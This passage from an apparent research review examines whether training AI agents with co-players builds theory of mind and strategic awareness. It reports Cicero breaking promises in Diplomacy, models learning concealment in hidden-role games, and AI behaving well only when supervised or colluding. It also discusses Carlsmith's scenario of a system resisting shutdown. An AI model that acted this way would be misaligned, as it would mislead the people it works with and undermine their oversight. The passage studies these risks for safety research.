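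$$u_i(a) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a), \qquad \lambda = 0.003$$

where $\tau_i(a)$ is how likely a person would be to choose action $a$ after the same conversation. Suppose the imitation network considers keeping a promise a hundred times as likely as breaking it. This favors keeping the promise by $0.003 \times \log 100$, or about 0.014 on the scale of the value function. If breaking the promise raised the expected value by more than that, Cicero would break it.

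A neighbor who relied on such a promise would have been misled, even if Cicero had planned to keep it when it sent the message. If deception requires intending to mislead at the time of speaking, this was a change of plan, not a lie. Cicero's filters also tended to block truthful messages that would have hurt its position, such as one telling a neighbor about a planned attack. In a test on 1,013 messages, the filter for messages that contradicted Cicero's plan caught 65 percent of the contradictory ones.

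The researchers also concealed which games included an AI until the study was over, although the website tells users that it has taken part in AI research. One player suspected that an account was a bot, but nobody in the league identified Cicero as an AI.

### Answering questions about beliefs and acting on them

Language models have since done well on many written tests of theory of mind. Nguyen's March 2025 survey cites studies in which GPT-4 performed like children aged seven to ten, or like adults on some standard tasks, including false-belief questions. In one study, language models outperformed people on sixth-order questions, which involve six nested mental states ("what Anna thinks Ben believes Carla wants" has three). But most models failed harder tests. These results are too old to show what the models of late 2026 can do.

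Models can also infer facts about the people they talk to. The survey describes a study in which models estimated writers' age, gender, education and social status from their text, even after it was anonymized. In another study, researchers trained linear probes to read a user's characteristics from a model's internal activity. The probes were almost perfect on the original data and averaged 80 percent accuracy on real human conversations, improving as a conversation went on. Knowing someone's age or education may help predict their choices, but neither study tested this in a game.

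Most theory-of-mind tests for language models consist only of questions. A model may correctly answer that Sally will look for her marble in the basket, yet fail to tell her that it is in the box when its task is to help her find it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) discusses this kind of difference between literal and functional theory of mind as the "literal–functional gap".

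Agents in games show signs of a similar gap. Hypothetical Minds could identify an opponent's strategy and still lose reward through inefficient movement, and some agents in the Concordia contest lost track of their goals. Before Cicero's designers connected its language model to the game state and a planner, about a quarter of its messages did not fit the plan. Nguyen recommends testing theory of mind in realistic settings, such as personal assistants and simulated social platforms, where a model has to use what it has inferred.

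## Whether these capacities lead to treating humans as strategic actors

An agent treats people as strategic actors if it represents them as having their own goals and beliefs and expects them to anticipate its actions and adjust. Experiments test parts of this ability, mostly with bots as co-players. Whether these parts could combine into the full ability matters for AI safety, because a system that worked against human control would need to predict how people would respond.

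### Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) calls the knowledge such a system would need "strategic awareness". He applies the term only to agentic planners, which use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A planner has strategic awareness if its models are broad, informed and sophisticated enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and maintaining different forms of power over humans and the real-world environment.

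As a rough test, Carlsmith suggests asking the system what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. A strategically aware planner could answer about as well as a person can, and would use that knowledge to plan. AlphaGo fails because its model covers only the Go board. Self-driving cars, as Carlsmith understood them, also fail, although they plan routes and predict traffic. He adds that a language model like GPT-3 would have to plan with the knowledge to qualify, not just have it.

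*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) replaces strategic awareness with situational awareness, meaning that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. A system could know both facts and still not know what controlling a data center would allow it to do. Strategic awareness doesn't imply a desire for power. Carlsmith's argument for danger also depends on the claim that some of these systems will have objectives their designers didn't intend.

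The definition has four parts, and training with co-players contributes to them unequally.

| Part | What co-players could teach | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| A model of people | How to infer a stranger's abilities, preferences and likely moves | What people in particular want, know and fear |
| A model of power over them | What follows from blocking, removing or extorting a player | Money, law, computing power and off switches |
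| Accuracy about the real world | Very little, since designers invent the maps and rules | Almost everything |
| Use in planning | How to act on information about a partner | Plans for situations unlike those in training |

A system can meet Carlsmith's planning requirement with any algorithm, as long as what it does is close enough to planning that the difference doesn't affect predictions of its behavior. A network trained by trial and error could therefore qualify. But an agent that learns to extort its co-players has thousands of games in which to find out what works, while a system that tried to prevent its own shutdown might get no practice.

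### Competition as a source of new problems

A learner without rivals can run out of things to learn. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a one-player version of Go, in which the player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who finds it has nothing left to discover. Adding a second player, who places a white stone after each black one, turns the game into ordinary Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

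An autocurriculum is the series of problems that learners create for one another. In Running with Scissors, for example, an opponent that switches from rock to paper changes an agent's best reply from paper to scissors. The agent then has to learn to find and collect scissors in time, and once it can, the opponent has a reason to switch again. Cooperation creates new problems too. A group can protect a shared pasture by punishing anyone who overgrazes it, but each member would rather leave the punishing to others, so the group needs another rule to address that.

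If the problems keep getting harder, an agent might eventually do best by modeling what its rivals want and expect. Leibo and colleagues describe a theory that human intelligence evolved in a similar way. In this theory, people gained rank in their group by manipulating others, which favored ever cleverer manipulators until brains could grow no larger.

Autocurricula don't always keep producing new strategies, however. Leibo and colleagues point out that rivals can cycle through the same ones, from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, especially if they forget old strategies. The same pressures act on other animals, which have not accumulated innovations as humans have. The researchers attribute this difference to humans' exceptionally long cultural memory, which lets new ideas build on old ones.

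An agent can improve steadily through competition without developing a model of anyone's mind. AlphaGo, one of the paper's main examples of self-play that keeps generating new strategies, became extremely good at Go without modeling anything beyond the board. Carlsmith uses it as an example of a system without strategic awareness.

### Social skill and human intelligence

Melting Pot 2.0 was motivated partly by Agapiou and colleagues' view that human perception, memory, attention and planning are unremarkable for a mammal of our size, and that people stand out for social abilities such as persuading, teaching, keeping promises and maintaining norms. They propose to work out how these abilities produce cooperation and to build them into AI. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) makes a related argument about imitation.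 It says that humans went from hunting and gathering to international video calls in 12,000 years by passing on knowledge, and suggests that agents that learn from one another could also grow in intelligence.

Comparing humans with other mammals shows at most which abilities humans have beyond those that mammals share. A reinforcement-learning agent starts without those shared abilities, so social training may do much less for it. An AI system may also reach the same result in a different way. Carlsmith thinks people have a poor record of predicting that AI will need an ability for a task because humans use it. The Melting Pot contest is a small example, since hand-written rules beat trained agents.

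Gemp and colleagues also say that agents must learn to interpret and adapt to human behavior if they are to interact with people in society. This gives designers a reason to want the ability, but it doesn't show that training with other agents would produce it.

### From many agents to people

A network like ToMnet might model people as just one more kind of agent if it were trained on a sufficiently varied population. But ToMnet itself did worse on a species of agent it had not trained on.

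People are also likely to differ from the training agents in ways that more observation won't reveal. Suppose an observer has trained only with helpers, who usually head for the level-2 item, and loners, who rarely do. It then plays with a person who heads for the item only when the observer does. If the observer heads for it half the time, the person will appear to do so at random half the time, and the observer will switch between wrongly classifying the person as a helper and as a loner. To predict this person, the observer would need to have learned that a co-player's behavior can depend on the observer's own behavior.

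Agents trained only with bots have worked well with people in Overcooked, but an agent can be a good partner in that game without predicting what the other player will do.

### Reward without minds and worlds without institutions

Agents can often earn reward without attributing goals or beliefs to anyone. Whether such agents understand their co-players depends on what "understand" means. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) uses a broad definition, under which an agent understands others if it adequately takes their behavior into account, even if its predictions are only implicit in a strategy shaped by evolution or trial and error. Tit-for-tat, for instance, is a good strategy partly because many players return cooperation and avoid provoking retaliation, but a program can follow it without representing either fact.

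By this standard, many of the agents in Melting Pot have some understanding of their co-players. But Dafoe and colleagues add that moving to a new form of cooperation often takes a deeper, more theoretical understanding than maintaining an existing one, because the players have no experience of the new form. Answering Carlsmith's two questions also seems to often take this deeper understanding, since a system may have to predict how people would react to something it has never tried.

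The simulated worlds also lack human institutions. Agapiou and colleagues think of training as a chance for agents to form an artificial civil society with its own norms and institutions, and Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which some agents learned to punish others for overusing a shared resource. An agent in such a world could learn that breaking a rule brings punishment, but it would not learn what a court or a bank does, or who can switch off a server.

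### Knowledge of people from text

Language models can learn about courts, banks and servers from text, and Carlsmith observes that training on large amounts of internet text is a poor way to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation. He can also imagine developers training agentic planners in multi-agent environments until they have a broad picture of how the world works, and then fine-tuning them for particular tasks.

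Text describes much of what the simulated worlds leave out, including what people want, how they gain and lose power, and how computers and companies work. A language model can learn this without ever having a co-player, which weakens the case that game-playing agents are a necessary step. It is less clear that a model can learn from text to use this knowledge in planning, the last part of Carlsmith's definition. Reinforcement learning might add that ability, and if the training takes place in games with other players, the model learns from both text and play.

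### Language models trained in multiplayer games

*SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game, and found that this improved their general reasoning. *Stratagem* (2026), however, argues that ordinary self-play teaches tricks specific to the game because it rewards only the final result. Even if self-play does improve general reasoning, that would not show that a model understands people better.

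Games with hidden roles are a closer test. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on three games in which a majority tries to identify hidden opponents by talking and voting. The model first learned to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won. It then trained by reinforcement learning, playing one seat alongside frozen copies of itself against the larger Gemma-3-27B. Apart from a penalty for unreadable answers, its reward depended only on whether it won or lost.

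The table shows the percentage of games it won, including three games and an opponent that it had not trained with.

| Games | Opponent | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Gemma-3-27B | 56.7 | 81.1 |
| New | Gemma-3-27B | 39.7 | 54.4 |
| Trained | Qwen3.8-27B (new) | 46.4 | 57.2 |
| New | Qwen3.8-27B (new) | 31.9 | 37.5 |

Some of the skill carried over, but the gain shrank as the tests became less like the training conditions. The gain also varied between runs. When He and colleagues repeated the training, the model's win rate on new games against Gemma reached 51.4 percent and then fell to 38.1 percent, slightly below where it had started. Training for too long led to formulaic messages and rigid habits.

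*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that training was unreliable when rewards depended only on winning or losing. In Werewolf, where villagers try to identify the wolves among them, the average reward peaked at 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. One likely reason is that it is hard to tell from the final result which of an agent's many messages helped.

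The method of He and colleagues shows the difficulty, because it gives every turn in a game the same weight, based on the game's result. It plays each starting position eight times and standardizes the results by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of the eight games are wins, each turn gets a weight of about +1.7 in the wins and about −0.6 in the losses. A foolish accusation in a game the team happened to win therefore counts as good play. The method still worked on the games used in training, perhaps because the model had first imitated winning players.

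Zhang and colleagues got clearer results by rewarding particular skills. When they rewarded a model for working out each player's team in Avalon, another hidden-role game, its accuracy rose from about 0.55 to 0.78 during training. In Werewolf, accuracy improved most on later days, when the model had seen more accusations and votes. Models also learned to steer other players' votes, although this depended more on the exact reward. However, a hidden role is a fact about the game, so identifying it is not the same as working out what another player believes.

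*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) moved closer to everyday dealings with people by training a 4-billion-parameter model at Microsoft Research to negotiate on a user's behalf in six settings, including job interviews, price bargaining and scheduling. Leading general-purpose models tended to give up contested positions too easily, which the paper attributes to training that rewards being agreeable. When buying, the trained model made a first offer below its target price 78 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent before training. A single version for all six settings scored 0.627 on average, about the same as GPT-4.1 at 0.625.

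Training in one negotiation setting helped the model in others with a similar structure, but it did not transfer between settings that were unlike the rest. Models were also trained to write down what the other party wanted, act, and then predict the other party's next move. In every setting, learning from these full records worked better than learning from the actions alone. How well a negotiation went was related to the accuracy of the predicted moves but not to the accuracy of the inferred preferences. So even in conversations about jobs and prices, predicting the other party seems to have mattered more than attributing goals to it.

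These experiments show that reinforcement learning can change how language models use what they know about other players. None tested whether this training helps a model better understand what power over people would bring, or makes the model more likely to consider such power when planning.

### How understanding helps both cooperation and manipulation

Dafoe and colleagues use a simple game to explain why cooperation often requires understanding. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose between topics C and D. The table lists Row's payoff first.

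| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row chooses D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column does better with C whatever Row does. If Row doesn't know this and gives C a probability of $p$, choosing C is worth $1.1p - 0.1$ to Row and choosing D is worth $1 - p$. Row will therefore choose D whenever $p$ is below about 0.52, and will get 0 while Column gets 0.5. If Row knew Column's preferences, it would choose C and both would get 1.

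The same knowledge can help one player exploit another. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each would rather the other swerved. If one driver knows that the other will swerve when convinced that a crash is coming, the first can gain by making a credible threat to go straight. In the paper's version, if only one driver swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5, while each gets 1 if both swerve. Dafoe and colleagues make the same point about communication. To cooperate with someone whose interests partly conflict with its own, an agent has to send messages that others will believe and recognize when others are lying, but both skills are also useful to an agent that lies.

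Understanding can undermine cooperation even without deception. If two players know that their Prisoner's Dilemma will last ten rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Players who can't follow the reasoning that far, or don't expect the other to, may go on cooperating.

Later papers extend the argument to advanced AI. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) calls a better theory of mind "dual-use" because AI systems need it both to cooperate with people and to deceive them, for instance by behaving well only when supervised. Nguyen's *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that language-model agents with an advanced theory of mind could exploit one another, collude, or escalate conflicts beyond human control.

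### Whether the research makes AI safer

One reason to pursue this research is that agents that understand others poorly can also cause harm. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists deficient theory of mind among six main ways a group of AI agents can fail, because agents that make wrong assumptions about what others know or intend cannot coordinate.

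In a driving simulation described in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one language model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian conventions. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The two models shared a goal, so the failures came from incompatible conventions rather than a conflict of interest.

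Dafoe and colleagues also hypothesize that large, widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to do more good than harm. They reason that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while gains in the ability to coerce tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, just as two chess players who both improve are still evenly matched. They concede that cooperation can harm outsiders, as when companies collude on prices.

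The gains cancel out only if both sides share them. If AI systems get better at reading and persuading people while people get no better at reading AI systems, the advantage goes to whoever controls the systems, or to the systems themselves. Dafoe and colleagues suggest favoring skills and tools that help cooperation more than coercion, such as trusted mediators and contracts that bind all parties. They also acknowledge that competition between groups may be one of the best ways to teach cooperation, but may be hard to use without also teaching coercion.

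Hammond and colleagues, including Leibo and Hughes, focus on the danger that competition in autocurricula could teach agents unwanted behavior. They cite an experiment in which an agent learned to use a shared communication channel to manipulate others, and warn that agents that keep adapting to one another could develop capabilities that nobody can predict. They recommend testing agents with many kinds of co-players, designing training environments that reward cooperation, and setting up situations in which an agent appears to be unobserved, to see whether it then turns on the others.

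Part of this disagreement is about whether developers can teach agents to understand others without also teaching them to deceive, and results from He and colleagues offer some evidence. Across all six games, reinforcement learning raised the model's win rate against an unfamiliar opponent from 40.8 to 57.2 percent when it was on the side that had to find the hidden players. When it had to stay hidden, its win rate against that opponent stayed at 37.5 percent, even though its win rate against the opponent it trained with rose from 51.9 to 74.4 percent. In this run, only the improvement in detection carried over to a new opponent. But training against a wider range of opponents, the usual way to make a skill carry over, might make concealment carry over too.
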